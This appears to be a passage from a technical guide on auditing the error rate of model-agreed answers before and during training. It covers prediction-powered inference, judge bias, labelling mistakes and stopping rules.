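Suppose the evidence check flagged 22 of the 300 labelled answers (7.3%) and people found that 28 were wrong (9.3%). Among the 8,300 unlabelled answers, the check flagged 699 (8.4%). The estimated error rate is then $8.4\% - (7.3\% - 9.3\%) = 10.4\%$. It is higher than 9.3% because a smaller share of the labelled answers were flagged than of the unlabelled ones, so a smaller share were probably wrong.

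The correction works even with a poor reader, because a reader that misses many shared errors will also miss them in the labelled sample, which makes the correction larger. Without the correction, the estimated error rate from the reader that shared the models' mistakes would be 5.8%, with a margin of about half a point, when the true rate is 9.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem. In its experiments with a substantially biased judge, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about as often as they should.

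The method requires that the labelled answers be a random sample of the same population, and that the model giving the verdicts did not train on those labels. The 95% interval is:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The two variances measure how much the model's mistakes vary and how much its verdicts vary. If the mistakes vary more than the labels, the interval is wider than it would be without the model. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing a weight from the data, usually between 0 (ignore the model) and 1 (use it fully), and multiplying the verdicts by it. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the model is biased.

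For the running example with 300 labels, these are the margins in percentage points:

| Method | Reader with independent errors | Reader that shares the models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ±3.3 | ±3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±3.1 | ±3.6 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±2.8 | ±3.1 |
| Proportional sampling from the three groups | ±2.7 | ±3.1 |

Sampling by group does as well as the best correction here and is simpler. Liu and colleagues found much the same with real data. After they sampled in proportion from ten groups with similar scores, the best simple correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Prediction-powered inference is most useful when the labels already exist, because it is then too late to sample by group.

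### Mistakes by the people who label

Human labels can be wrong more often than the models they are meant to test. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents and found that about 10.5% had the wrong category, while the best model's reported error rate was 1.2%. Labels were wrong for 1.5% of résumés but 31.3% of letters. The original release did not define its categories, so anyone planning an audit should first write down the rules for right and wrong answers.

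Labelling mistakes distort an audit most when the models are accurate. Suppose a labeller marks 2% of right answers as wrong and misses 10% of the wrong ones. A true error rate of 9.3% would appear as 10.2%, which is close, but a true rate of 1% would appear as 2.9%.

A labeller who has the same misconception as the models can mark their shared error as correct. Labellers should consult a source and answer before they see what the models said. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw the model's output only after making their own judgement. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose not showing experts the model's scores at all, but they have not yet carried out that stage.

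A second labeller helps to show how reliable the labels are. In Scarinci and colleagues' audit, a second person labelled the 400 cases without seeing the first person's labels or the panel's votes, and the two agreed on 395. That is excellent agreement, but the five disputed cases are still a large number next to the 12 errors that the audit found. (The paper also reports that the second person would have overturned only five labels, which is inconsistent with the two people disagreeing on just five cases.)

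If the budget does not allow two labels for every case, auditors can use the models' answers to choose which labels to check. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) flagged 134 of 1,500 questions about images because every usable model answer was the same and contradicted the reference answer. People still have to decide whether the models or the reference answer is right, since two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. In an audit of agreed answers, a second person could check all 28 cases marked wrong and a random selection of the 272 marked right, because checking only the 28 could lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

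### When to audit and when to stop

The builder should run the first audit before training, while they can still decide not to use the agreed answers. They should set a limit on the error rate in advance and train on the answers only if the whole interval is below it. With 28 errors in 300 answers, the upper end of the interval is 13.2%, so the answers would pass a limit of 15%. If the limit were 10%, the builder would need more labels or a better filter.

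*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* recommends repeating a small audit throughout a training loop, because training changes the student's errors. Each round needs new questions. If the builder adds audited answers to the training data, the student may learn them, and the builder can no longer use those questions to measure how the student performs on others.

A change to either model also calls for a new audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether a judge's error rates on one model's answers can be used to correct the judge's scores for another model. Fiedler rated each judge by the share of right answers it passed minus the share of wrong answers it passed, so a judge that guessed would score 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. Using the same correction for both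 models could make the more accurate one look clearly worse.

The clearest reason to stop training is a fall in the student's accuracy on randomly chosen questions with trusted labels. Another reason is that rejections keep falling while the errors found in the audit do not, as in the four-round example. More rounds would then cost money without fixing the remaining errors.

A rise in shared errors is harder to interpret, because a student that copies its teacher can share more errors with it and still be more accurate overall. An audit should measure the student's accuracy on all questions as well as the error rate among agreed answers.

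The limits must also allow for chance. With 300 labels per round, a rise from 28 errors to 40 could be chance, but a rise to 45 is unlikely to be. Over ten rounds, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will miss the true rate. After one bad result, the builder should pause training and draw a second sample. If that confirms the problem, the safest course is to return to the last version of the student that passed.
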